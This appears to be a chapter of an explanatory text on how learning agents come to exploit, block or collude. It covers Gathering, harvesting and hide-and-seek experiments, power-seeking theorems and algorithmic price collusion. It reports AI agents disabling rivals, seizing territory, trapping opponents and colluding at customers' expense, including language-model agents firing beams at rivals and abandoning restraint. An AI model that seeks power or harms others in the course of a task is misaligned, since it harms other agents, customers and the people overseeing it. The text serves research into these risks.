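The change in behaviour can be sudden. Leibo and colleagues' agents chose every action at random at first, and 10% of their actions at random by the end. At that final setting, an agent that estimates eating to be its best action in some situation shoves there about 1% of the time. Once its estimate for shoving is higher, it shoves there about 91% of the time. A policy-gradient learner shifts more gradually. In both cases, shoving more often gives the agent practice, which raises its success rate and so the estimated value of shoving.

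The process can also stall. A forager that tries the long approach while it still misses nine times out of ten loses about 0.28 apples per attempt, so its learning rule makes further attempts less likely before it becomes skilled. Whether it ever learns to attack may depend on how many easy opportunities it meets early on.

### Unrelated goals and shared means

The foragers conflict because they are rewarded for collecting the same apples. A broader argument holds that agents with quite different goals will also tend to conflict, because they need many of the same things to achieve those goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called these widely useful things convergent instrumental values. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, formalised part of this idea. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and measures it by how well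 an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

An agent at a fork can take one path to a single cell, where it must stay, or another to a room where it can choose among three cells. If the four cells have independent random rewards between 0 and 1, the best cell is in the room three times out of four. On average, the best cell in the room gives 0.75 per step and the single cell gives 0.5. The theorems generalise this to any case where one region contains a copy of everything another offers and more. At least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states then favour the larger region as favour the smaller one.

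These theorems are about one agent, and Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) examined the two-agent case in a small maze. They computed one agent's best policy for each of many random reward functions, froze those policies, and computed the second agent's best responses. The two agents' rewards were statistically independent, so neither agent had a goal that opposed the other's. Even so, across positions in the maze, one agent's power correlated negatively with the other's.

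Preventing the agents from passing through each other had opposite effects at low and high discount factors. The correlation went from −0.54 to −0.45 at γ = 0.1, and from −0.32 to −0.45 at γ = 0.99. The short-sighted agents became less opposed because both did badly when they stood next to each other. The far-sighted agents became more opposed because the second agent could now trap the first in a dead-end corridor, and it had the most power in the positions that allowed this. Harris and simonsdsuo also mention, without showing the data, that signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. The forager's attack has a similar threshold for a similar reason, since blocking brings reward only later. But the first agent in the maze could not adapt, so it never learned to stay out of the corridor.

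A theorem by Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, covers constant-sum games, in which the players always divide a fixed total. A player's power is the best it could do given what the others are currently doing. The players' powers add up to at least the fixed total, and equal it only at equilibrium. For example, two players each show a coin, and player 1 wins a point if the coins match, while player 2 wins it if they differ. If player 1 always shows tails and player 2 always shows heads, player 2 wins every time, but player 1 could win every time by switching. Each has a power of 1, for a total of 2. If both show heads half the time at random, neither can expect more than 0.5, and the total is 1. Once players stop making mistakes that others could exploit, one player can gain power only if another loses it. However, the theorem assumes complete opposition from the start, so it cannot show that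 agents with mixed motives will come to oppose each other.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the inference that if something is useful for many goals, many agents will pursue it. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This objection has little force for a forager whose reward counts only fruit, since nothing in that reward could outweigh the fruit. It has more force for systems whose training has given them other concerns. Thorstad's main target is the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is much stronger than any claim about the fruit patch.

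Thorstad also objects to the way states are counted. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a single state with no exits, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces that state with a large network of connected but harmless states, such as counting sheep. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour entering the network and never leaving. If that conclusion seems silly, the number of states is a poor guide to what a real agent will do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues more moderately that the convergence claim contains some truth but may predict little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

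Turner has since added a caution to Stavrianos's post. He writes that reward does not simply specify a goal, and that it often acts more like a setting for how strongly each piece of experience changes the system. Theorems about optimal policies therefore apply to a trained agent only to the extent that training has brought its behaviour close to optimal.

There is thus most reason to expect conflict where agents clearly compete for something scarce. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that virtually all real strategic interactions of interest involve mixed motives, which makes conflict possible in most of them but not inevitable. A selfish agent can also benefit more from another agent when that other agent is strong than when it is weak.

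### When generosity is the selfish choice

In *Generosity, Selfishness and Exploitation as Optimal Greedy Strategies for Resource Sharing* (2019), Mazzolini and Celani analysed such a case, inspired by vampire bats. A bat fails to find blood on about 18% of nights and can starve after two nights without any. Bats that have fed often share blood with unrelated bats that have not.

In each round, the model randomly selects one of two players to gather food. That player gathers an amount a if healthy and nothing if exhausted. It then either splits the food equally or keeps a larger share, (1 + δ)/2 of the total, where δ is between 0 and 1. A player that receives less than a threshold θ is exhausted in the next round. Each player maximises only the discounted sum of its own food.

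With a = 1, θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, suppose both players are equally likely to be chosen to gather. If they always split equally, each receives 0.5 per round, for a return of 0.5/(1 − γ). A selfish gatherer keeps 0.75 but leaves its partner too exhausted to gather. Once the partner is chosen, nobody eats and both are exhausted for good, so the selfish return is 0.75/(1 − γ/2). At γ = 0.9, generosity returns 5 and selfishness about 1.4. At γ = 0.4, generosity returns about 0.83 and selfishness about 0.94. The two are equal at γ = 0.5, which corresponds to an expected two rounds of play.

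The greedy optimum changes when one player does most of the gathering. If the first player gathers 90% of the time, the optimal strategies are:

| Discount factor | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.56 | selfish | selfish |
| About 0.56 to 0.83 | selfish | generous |
| Above about 0.83 | generous | generous |

In the middle range, the first player can do well with an exhausted partner because it seldom needs one. The second player shares equally if it gets the chance, because it depends on a healthy first player for its quarter of later meals. Mazzolini and Celani call this exploitation, although most of the first player's extra food comes from its own gathering. The arrangement is optimal for both players only while the second gets something. If a selfish gatherer keeps everything (δ = 1), the second player has no reason to keep the first healthy, and this range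 disappears.

More food does not always make the players more generous. With θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, generosity can be optimal only if a healthy gatherer collects at least 1 unit but less than 2. Below 1, half the food is not enough to keep the partner healthy, so sharing has no later benefit. At 2 or more, even a quarter is enough, so the gatherer can keep the rest without weakening its partner.

This generosity does not depend on reciprocity. A player only needs to see whether its partner is healthy, not remember what the partner did before. The gatherer loses exactly as much by giving as the recipient gains. Mazzolini and Celani note that cooperation is not stable at this ratio in standard evolutionary models of reciprocity.

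A long horizon therefore makes the forager in one model more aggressive, because a weakened rival leaves it more food, but makes the bat in the other more generous, because a weakened partner brings it less. Neither agent gives any weight to the other's welfare in itself.

Mazzolini and Celani calculated optimal strategies without training learners to find them. Willis and colleagues show how a learner can miss such an optimum. In their game Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose among several kinds of mushroom. A red one gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 points divided among all five, or 0.4 each. Eating either kind makes more of that kind grow. Over a whole episode, green mushrooms are the better choice even for a selfish agent, because it later receives a share each time another agent eats one. But those points arrive many steps after the choice, and PPO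 learners trained in the full group from the start ate red mushrooms almost exclusively. They learned to prefer green ones when the researchers began with a single player, for whom a green mushroom is worth the full 2 points, and added the others one by one.

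## Blocking rivals and seizing resources in simulated worlds

The foraging calculation predicts that driving off a rival benefits the attacker when food is scarce, the rival stays away long enough, and the attacker values later reward enough. Leibo and colleagues had already tested each of these conditions on learning agents in 2017, in a game called Gathering. Researchers were still building new versions of the game in 2026.

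### Gathering

Two agents move around a small grid and score 1 point for each apple they collect. A collected apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent sees only part of the grid, and at every step it can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a fixed time. A hit changes neither agent's score, so an attacker can benefit only by collecting apples while its rival is away.

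Each agent learned independently, with its own small deep Q-network. The agents trained for 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Leibo and colleagues repeated the training with different regrowth times for the apples and different removal times for the agents, and measured how often the trained agents fired while both were in play.

The agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the target for a long time. They fired less when apples grew back quickly or the target soon returned, and both results fit the calculation. The learning rule and the reward were the same in every version, so the difference in aggression came from these two features of the world the agents learned in.

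A firing rate does not show what the attacks did to each side's score. To find out, Leibo and colleagues used simulation to fill in the kind of table described earlier, which compares whole policies. This is called an empirical payoff table. They took peaceful policies from agents that had trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive policies from agents that had trained with scarce apples and long removals. Each match lasted one episode, and they repeated the matches until the average scores settled. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

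| | Other is peaceful | Other is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful** | 100, 100 | 30, 140 |
| **Aggressive** | 140, 30 | 60, 60 |

Here T is 140, R is 100, P is 60 and S is 30, so both greed and fear are present and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the peaceful policy is the baseline, an aggressive agent facing a peaceful one also meets all three conditions for exploitation.

Leibo and colleagues built a payoff table for each combination of regrowth and removal times. Some of the tables were not social dilemmas, but most of the rest were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed comes from the chance to have all the apples. The fear arises because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some.

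A weakness of this method is that the policies in a table were not necessarily trained under the conditions in which they were compared. A table therefore shows what agents would earn if they could pick a ready-made policy, but not which policy a learner would find.

### Wolfpack, where hunting alone is easier

That gap matters in Wolfpack, the other game in the same paper, in which two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The larger reward reflects the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one.

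Leibo and colleagues varied the distance and the size of the group bonus, and the wolves made more of their captures together as either increased. The wolves learned two ways to do this. Sometimes they found each other first and then hunted as a pair. Other times, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before touching it.

In Wolfpack, a wolf that hunts alone counts as the defector, but its behaviour does not meet all three conditions for exploitation. Its partner misses a share of the prey, but the lone wolf would earn just as much from that capture if the partner did not exist. Wolfpack is therefore mainly useful here as a comparison.

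Depending on the settings, Wolfpack's payoff tables were those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt. Some had the same structure as Gathering's, so a theory that considered only payoffs would predict the same behaviour in both games. The games differ, however, in which policy is easier to learn. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring the other agent, but attacking requires aiming at a moving target. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore its partner, while cooperating requires the two to coordinate.

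Leibo and colleagues trained agents with networks of different sizes. They also varied the discount factor and the size of the experience store, which holds the recent steps from which a deep Q-network learns.

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | rises | falls |
| Higher discount factor | rises | rises |
| Larger experience store | falls | falls |

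A larger network can represent a more complicated policy, so it helped agents to attack in Gathering and to hunt together in Wolfpack. This is evidence that more capable learners are not always more exploitative. The effect of extra capability depends on whether harming others or cooperating with them is harder to learn, and this can vary even within one kind of situation. Leibo and colleagues note that standing aside to let a partner through a narrow corridor and blocking a rival from passing both take coordination. However, their default network had only two hidden layers of 32 units, which left barely enough room for the harder policy, so the result may not apply to agents that can easily learn both.

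In Gathering, agents attacked more if they discounted the future less, as the foraging calculation predicts. But even patient agents did not learn to attack when apples were very plentiful.

The experience store held either 100,000 or 1,000,000 steps. A larger store gives an agent more examples of the other agent's behaviour. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this helps the target more than the attacker, because learning to dodge benefits more from extra experience than learning to aim does. In Wolfpack, the larger store gave the wolves more examples from which to learn to coordinate.

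### Harvesting a resource that can run out

In Gathering, the researchers decided how scarce the apples were. Perolat and colleagues, three of whom (including Leibo) had also worked on Gathering, made scarcity depend on what the agents did. In their harvesting game, an apple's chance of growing back depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
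|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never grows back |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Suppose five apple sites form a plus sign, so that each is within two squares of all the others. A forager that takes all five apples gets no more for the rest of the episode. If it always leaves three, each of the two empty sites has a 5% chance of regrowth per step, so the patch yields one apple every ten steps on average, or about 100 over a 1,000-step episode. If it leaves only two, the yield falls to about 30.

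An agent that trained alone on a small map learned to harvest almost optimally. It had a strong incentive to do so, since it would have suffered the whole loss from stripping a patch.

In groups of twelve, by contrast, the agents spent roughly the first 900 episodes getting better at finding apples and learning not to use their beam, which gained them nothing while apples were plentiful. By the end of that period, they were harvesting apples faster than the apples could regrow. At the worst point, they had stripped the map by about halfway through each episode.

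The agents began fighting at around episode 1,500, when they discovered that if very few apples are left, an agent can save some for itself by removing a rival. At first they did this only when apples were extremely scarce, but later they did it even when apples were increasingly plentiful. The agents' own harvesting had caused the scarcity that made attacks worthwhile, as no researcher had imposed it.

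The total harvest then recovered while peace declined, because fewer agents were harvesting at once. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode, and the final level of sustainability was considerably lower, which supports this explanation.

### When exclusion preserves the resource

An agent that can keep all others out of an area has the same reason to conserve as an agent that lives alone. To see whether learners would discover this, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to hold a territory in a smaller part of the map than the others used, driving them out with its beam and keeping a healthy stock of apples inside. The other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map, and each collected fewer apples than the agent with the beam.

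In a further experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, and walls divided the map into regions. When each region had only one entrance, the first agent to learn how to guard one could take most of the rewards for a long time. With more entrances, or no walls, being first brought no such advantage. The advantage eventually disappeared if the regions were equally productive, but if apples grew back faster in one region than in the others, the other agents never caught up with the early leader.

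The agents in this experiment started with the same abilities, so the inequality came from the order in which they learned and from the map. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) describes a similar inequality between two deep Q-networks that learned to avoid collisions. Their starting positions were symmetrical, but one ended up with more of the burden of avoidance.

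Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram, which extends the payoff table to larger groups, to see whether tagging increased an agent's return at a given stage of training. The diagram plots the average return from each of two policies against the number of agents that follow one of them. After 3,000 episodes, agents with a tagging policy earned more than those without one, whatever the mix of the group, so the only equilibrium was for every agent to tag. But the group as a whole earned the most when seven agents did not tag.

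The same diagram shows that when more than five agents refrained from tagging, converting one of them to tagging lowered the returns of the existing taggers but raised the average return of those who still refrained, presumably because the apples were harvested less heavily. The second condition for exploitation, that the other agent loses, therefore fails for the average non-tagger. Because an average does not show how the gain was distributed, the condition may still hold for particular agents, such as one that lives next to a guarded territory and spends much of its time out of play.

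The benefit of exclusion also depends on the alternative. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the harvesting game for modern hardware, with one open map and two maps whose rooms agents can defend. They trained agents with PPO, once giving each agent only its own reward and once giving all agents a common reward.

| Map | Mean return, own reward | Mean return, common reward |
|---|---|---|
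| Open | 67 | 420 |
| Rooms with one entrance | 71 | 338 |
| Rooms with two entrances | 69 | 342 |

When the agents shared a common reward, they learned to leave apples unpicked and collected about five to six times as much. Keeping some agents out may therefore help when selfish agents would destroy the orchard, but restraint works much better.

The table also shows that exclusion does not always emerge. Guo and colleagues' selfish agents could defend the rooms by firing at intruders, but they did hardly any better there than on the open map, possibly because the main training runs used a single network for all the agents. Sharing a network makes it harder for one agent to become an owner while the rest learn to stay away. Perolat and colleagues trained each agent separately and used a different learning method, which may also have mattered.

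Guo and colleagues then put selfish agents among agents that had learned restraint. On the open map, a single selfish agent severely reduced the others' returns, because it would pick the last apple in a patch and so end regrowth there. Walls can protect a resource even when no agent is guarding it. When walls divided the apples between two rooms with one entrance each, it took more than one selfish agent to reduce returns that severely, because a lone one that had stripped one room had to find the entrance to the other.

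*In Trust We Survive* (2026) found that conflict and depletion increased together in a foraging grid where each agent's reward depended only on the resources it collected itself. Over 30 runs, learners without an added trust mechanism clashed more often than those with one and left fewer resources at the end. The clashes presumably wasted effort without reducing the number of harvesters, so they did not relieve pressure on the resources.

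Unequal power does not preserve a resource by itself, either. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four language-model agents drew money from a common pool for up to 12 rounds. Whatever remained doubled after each round, up to a maximum of $120. Agents with equal power kept the pool near its maximum, but greater inequality led to earlier and more frequent collapse. The tagging agent in the harvesting game alone would benefit from its territory, whereas a powerful agent that leaves money in a common pool shares the benefit with others.

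### Hide-and-seek and the locked ramps

Agents can also block rivals by taking away the objects they need. In the best-known example, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated three-dimensional world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders score 1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers score the opposite. For the first 40% of each 240-step episode, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

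Agents can grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so locking an object also keeps it from the other team. The reward depends on boxes, ramps and locks only through their effect on who can see whom.

The agents trained by self-play, and each team's progress set a new problem for the other:

1. The hiders learned to run away and the seekers to chase them.
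2. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to push a ramp against a shelter and climb in.
4. Another 10 million episodes later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before building their shelter.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the shelter. The simulator allowed this because an agent could push itself along while holding the box beneath it.
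6. The hiders learned to lock every box they were not using before they built.

Locking the ramps away at the edge helps the hiders only because it stops the seekers from using them, just as shoving a rival helps only through its effect on the rival. It also reduces what the seekers can do, which is the kind of loss that Yang and colleagues measured as disempowerment.

Whether locking the ramps away is exploitation depends on the baseline, as in chess. It meets all three conditions if the baseline is a hider that leaves the ramps alone, but it is only good play if the baseline is competent play within the rules. The second baseline is more natural because the two teams' rewards are exact opposites, so the hiders had no cooperative outcome to abandon, and because the designers supplied the locks as part of the game.

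The experiment is still relevant to agents with mixed motives, because it shows that agents can learn very indirect ways to block rivals. A hider has to move a ramp before any seeker can touch it, and the move brings a reward only much later, when a seeker fails to climb in. In Gathering, by contrast, the attacker acts directly on its rival.

A variant of the game produced a more direct form of blocking. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pieces of food over the central part of a room and rewarded two seekers for eating them. Three hiders received the negative of the seekers' reward, and again had time to prepare while the seekers could not move. The hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes, although the researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food. While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance, ready to close the trap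 without blocking its teammates' way out.

This looks more like exploitation than locking the ramps does, but it is closer to spite in the sense used earlier, because the hiders were rewarded for the seekers' loss itself. It shows that a learner may find it easier to disable a rival than to protect a resource from it, even when the designers expected it to protect the resource. This isn't evidence that an agent rewarded for getting its own food would do the same.

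The hide-and-seek agents also had more help in training than the independent learners in Gathering. Each agent acted only on what it could see, but the value estimates used in training were based on the complete state of the game. Without that information, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got beyond using ramps. When Baker and colleagues made the worlds less varied by removing the walls and fixing the team sizes, the boxes and the starting positions, the agents went through only two of the six stages. If a learner does not develop a blocking strategy in a simple world, that is therefore weak evidence that the same kind of learner would not develop one in a richer world.

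### Beyond small grids

These experiments are limited because the designers of all these worlds built in the means of attack. The results show when a learner will use such a tool, but not how readily it would find a way to harm others in a world with no action for that purpose. The case of the trapped seekers comes closest to an exception, since boxes are not weapons.

The agents also lacked most of the ways people settle conflicts. Perolat and colleagues point out that their agents could not bargain, build consensus or appeal to officials, and they call their model reductionist. Baker and colleagues expected no strategies beyond the six to emerge in their original world. In both Gathering and the harvesting game, each agent began with no knowledge and learned in one small world, so there was little reason to expect its habits to carry over to another.

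Work from 2026 has relaxed some of these limits by putting language models into the same games. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had a language model write a program for playing Gathering, tested it by having ten agents run it, and asked the model to revise it three times. Gallego always told the model to maximise the reward per agent. After each test, he gave the model either the average reward alone or the average reward along with efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, the measures that Perolat and colleagues had introduced.

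With the reward alone, the models wrote programs that included elaborate combat routines. With the additional measures, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories, one for each agent, and never fired. The total harvest differed little. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs collected 4.58 apples per step with the reward alone and 4.59 with the additional measures, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's collected 3.47 and 3.53.

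It is odd that combat appeared at all, because when ten agents run the same program and the score is their average, taking an apple from a rival adds nothing to the score. The shared score also means that the peaceful programs are not evidence that self-interested agents would divide a territory peacefully. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which uses Gathering with four agents, states explicitly that cooperation between copies of one program results from joint optimisation and is not an equilibrium between self-interested agents.

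In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the original question. They placed teams of five language-model agents in a harvesting game, told each agent that only its own points would count for it, and hid which apples gave the most points and regrew fastest. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. The models were not trained on the game, but the agents could keep notes from one trial to the next. They could also fire a beam that sent its target back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps.

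Eight models played in teams of identical agents, and every team exhausted the orchard in every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard going longest and earned 13.5 points per agent, while the other models earned between 8.3 and 10.2. But from the third trial on, nearly all of its agents had concluded that leaving apples to regrow was not worthwhile because others would take them. When one Claude agent played with four other models, its advantage disappeared. The Claude agent wrote that "Apples held back mostly go to others" and stopped leaving any. The exact scores are uncertain because each model played on only three maps.

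The agents did use the beam. In one game between copies of GPT-6 Sol, two agents had sent a third back to a starting point three times by step 40. But no team preserved its orchard by driving agents out, which the agents in Perolat and colleagues' study had done. The language models had five trials to learn from, while the earlier agents had thousands of episodes, and the language models' beam removed a target for about half as long. In the mixed team, one Claude agent identified the rival that was stripping the most trees and fired at it. It noted for the next trial that one or two hits had not stopped the rival.

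## Why exploitative behaviour persists once it is learned

In Gathering, the game in which two agents can knock each other out with a beam, differences in aggression between training conditions appeared early and mostly lasted. When further training did change how often the agents fired, Leibo and colleagues noted, it almost always made them fire more. An argument with four premises would explain why exploitation lasts:

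1. Among defectors, an agent that cooperates alone loses by it.
2. Independent learners seldom learn reciprocity at the same time.
3. Victims adapt in ways that keep exploitation profitable.
4. A learned habit can continue after the reason for it has gone.

None of the four holds without exception.

### Cooperating alone

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent playing against others that always defect earns 1 per round by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and a learner that occasionally tries cooperating earns less each time it does.

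But many agents meet more than once, and an agent can then make its cooperation conditional. The best-known way to do so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, which one can also read as a 90% chance that the game continues after each round. The row player's return is then:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
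|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 13 | 10 |

Two reciprocators earn 3 in every round, for a return of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. A constant defector gets 4 from a reciprocator in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a return of 4 + 9 = 13. A reciprocator that meets a constant defector loses only in the first round, so its return is 9 instead of the 10 it would get by always defecting.

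If a share p of possible partners plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, tit-for-tat earns 9 + 21p on average and constant defection earns 10 + 3p. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more when more than 1 partner in 18 reciprocates. For other discount factors γ, the threshold is (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is half of all partners at γ = 0.5, 1 in 8 at γ = 0.8 and 1 in 198 at γ = 0.99. When γ is one third or less, tit-for-tat never earns more than constant defection, even if every partner reciprocates.

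The required patience depends on the payoffs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyses a version in which the temptation payoff is 5 instead of 4, and tit-for-tat is a best response to itself only if γ is at least two thirds. At γ = 0.6, an agent facing tit-for-tat does best by alternating between defecting and cooperating, because tit-for-tat punishes each defection for only one round. The paper also notes that a policy that ignores past moves can sustain only mutual defection, while one bit of memory is enough to sustain cooperation.

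Patient agents get stuck in mutual defection because, while learning, they lack partners that reciprocate. The payoffs alone would not keep them there.

### Why learners seldom find reciprocity together

In this game, an extra unit of cooperation lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, but a selfish learning rule leaves out the partner's gain. The agent gets part of that gain back if the partner reciprocates. Let r be the amount by which the partner is more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after the agent defects. In the long run, each unit of cooperation changes the agent's average payoff by −1 + 3r, so cooperating raises its payoff only if r is above one third. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) derive this condition in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* for strategies that respond only to the partner's last move. The value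 of r is 1 for a partner that plays tit-for-tat and 0 for one that always defects or always cooperates.

At the start of training, agents act more or less at random, so r is close to 0 and the best response is to defect. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) likewise argues that a seller's algorithm cannot learn to collude with a rival that sets random prices, because such a rival never punishes a price cut. By the time the partners act less randomly, they may already have learned to defect. An agent whose partners always defect never sees them cooperate, so its tendency to return cooperation has no effect on its reward, and reward cannot strengthen that tendency.

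*Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) adds an explanation based on timing. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting collects the gain before its partner reacts, so it overestimates what defecting will earn in the long run. Its partner learns that cooperating lowers its reward. When the researchers also trained each agent on imagined episodes in which the current situation continued, the agents learned to cooperate, which supports this explanation.

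Giving learners memory does not by itself prevent mutual defection. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of policy-gradient learners that could condition on both players' last moves. Over 50 runs, independent learners generally ended in mutual defection, although their policies could have represented tit-for-tat. Learners that took account of each other's learning reached tit-for-tat.

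Wolfe and Plotkin studied 2,500 simulated agents with random starting strategies. Each agent adjusted its strategy in the direction that most improved its average payoff against the whole population. The population ended in constant defection when every agent learned at the same rate, but it reached generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection, when the rates varied.

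In both populations, the agents first stopped forgiving defections. The slow learners in the mixed population still had much of their initial reciprocity then, so the others earned more reward by cooperating. Wolfe and Plotkin also proved that a population can recover cooperation after a disturbance if its learning rates vary, but not if they are uniform. Independent learners can thus learn to reciprocate without caring about one another, but this may depend on some of them being slow to learn selfishness.

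### Learners that cooperate at a customer's expense

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves that two Q-learners can move from constant mutual defection to a cooperative policy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise.

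The proof requires one step of memory, a small learning step, little random exploration and suitable starting estimates. The discount factor must also exceed (T − R)/(R − P), which is 0.5 for the payoffs used here. With γ at 0.9 and no exploration, the process works like this:

1. Both agents start by defecting. Each round earns them 1, so the estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks towards 10.
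2. The initial estimate for cooperating in that situation is higher, somewhere between 10 and about 19.5. Once the estimate for defecting falls below it, both agents cooperate and earn 3.
3. At first they defect again in the next round, and so alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation sinks towards about 19.5.
4. The initial estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation lies between about 19.5 and 30. Once it is the higher of the two, the agents cooperate in every round.

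The two agents share one table of estimates, so they switch in the same round and neither ever cooperates while the other defects. Agents that learn separately may switch in different rounds. Bertrand and colleagues' proof does not cover them, although they cooperated most of the time in earlier simulations that the paper cites. Exploration can also prevent cooperation. Agents that took the action with the lower estimate 20% of the time did not learn to cooperate.

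Pavlov also gives weak protection against a player that always defects. It cooperates again after every round of mutual defection, so the defector earns 4 and 1 in alternate rounds, averaging 2.5, while Pavlov averages 0.5.

Pricing algorithms are the best-known example of learned cooperation. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two competing sellers that each used Q-learning to choose among 15 prices. Each seller could see both prices from the previous period, and its reward was its own profit. Across a wide range of learning and exploration settings, the sellers gained 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over competitive pricing.

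Several conditions mattered:

- **Memory.** Sellers that could not see past prices made only modest extra profits.
- **Patience.** When the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the sellers' share of the possible extra profit fell from about 85% to 16%.
- **Few sellers.** Three sellers achieved 64% and four achieved 56%.
- **Long training.** At the midpoint of the settings, behaviour took about 850,000 periods to settle.

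If the baseline is competitive pricing, this cooperation lets the sellers jointly exploit their customers, because the sellers' gain comes from the higher prices customers pay. The customers in the simulation are only a demand formula and cannot retaliate. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports some evidence from real markets, where German petrol stations with a single local competitor earned higher margins once both stations used pricing software, but not when only one did. This is consistent with algorithmic collusion, but one cannot tell from the margins how the software produced them.

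Calvano and colleagues concluded that the simulated sellers had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reproduced this pattern in a very similar simulation with 1,024 pairs of sellers, then tested the trained policies with learning switched off.

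A forced price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as we would expect if sellers punish cheating. But a forced price increase was usually followed by the same drop in prices and return to the earlier pattern. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so the return after a price cut is not evidence of a special response to cheating. A seller could have raised its discounted profit by an average of 17.5% by following the best sustained plan for deviating, but the sellers had never found that plan.

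The most direct test of reciprocity used a scripted rival that kept its price high until undercut and priced competitively from then on. Within four periods, 77% of the trained sellers undercut it and never returned to cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment rules by hand in tables the same size as the sellers', so limited table size does not explain this behaviour.

This audit weakens the objection based on pricing. Selfish learners can reach high joint profits, but they may not learn reciprocity that they could use with other partners.

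### Victims that yield, strike back or escape

A victim that is also learning may find that its best response is to give in. In Chicken, a victim facing a constant aggressor earns 0 by resisting and 1 by yielding. Once the victim reliably yields, the aggressor earns 4 by continuing and would earn only 3 by relenting, so reward reinforces both agents' behaviour.

*Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* describes how such roles can arise between identical learners. Two deep Q-networks had to cross a grid to opposite or perpendicular edges, with a reward for arriving, a large penalty for colliding and a small penalty for each step. The agent that first found the reward learned to go straight across, while the other learned to step aside or wait because a detour was penalised less than a collision. Neither could then earn more reward by changing only its own behaviour.

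The paper does not report how many training runs produced this result. The result is also an imperfect example of exploitation, because in the paper's payoff table an agent that steps aside earns the same whatever the other agent does. Still, it shows how an early accident can become a lasting inequality that neither agent has an incentive to end.

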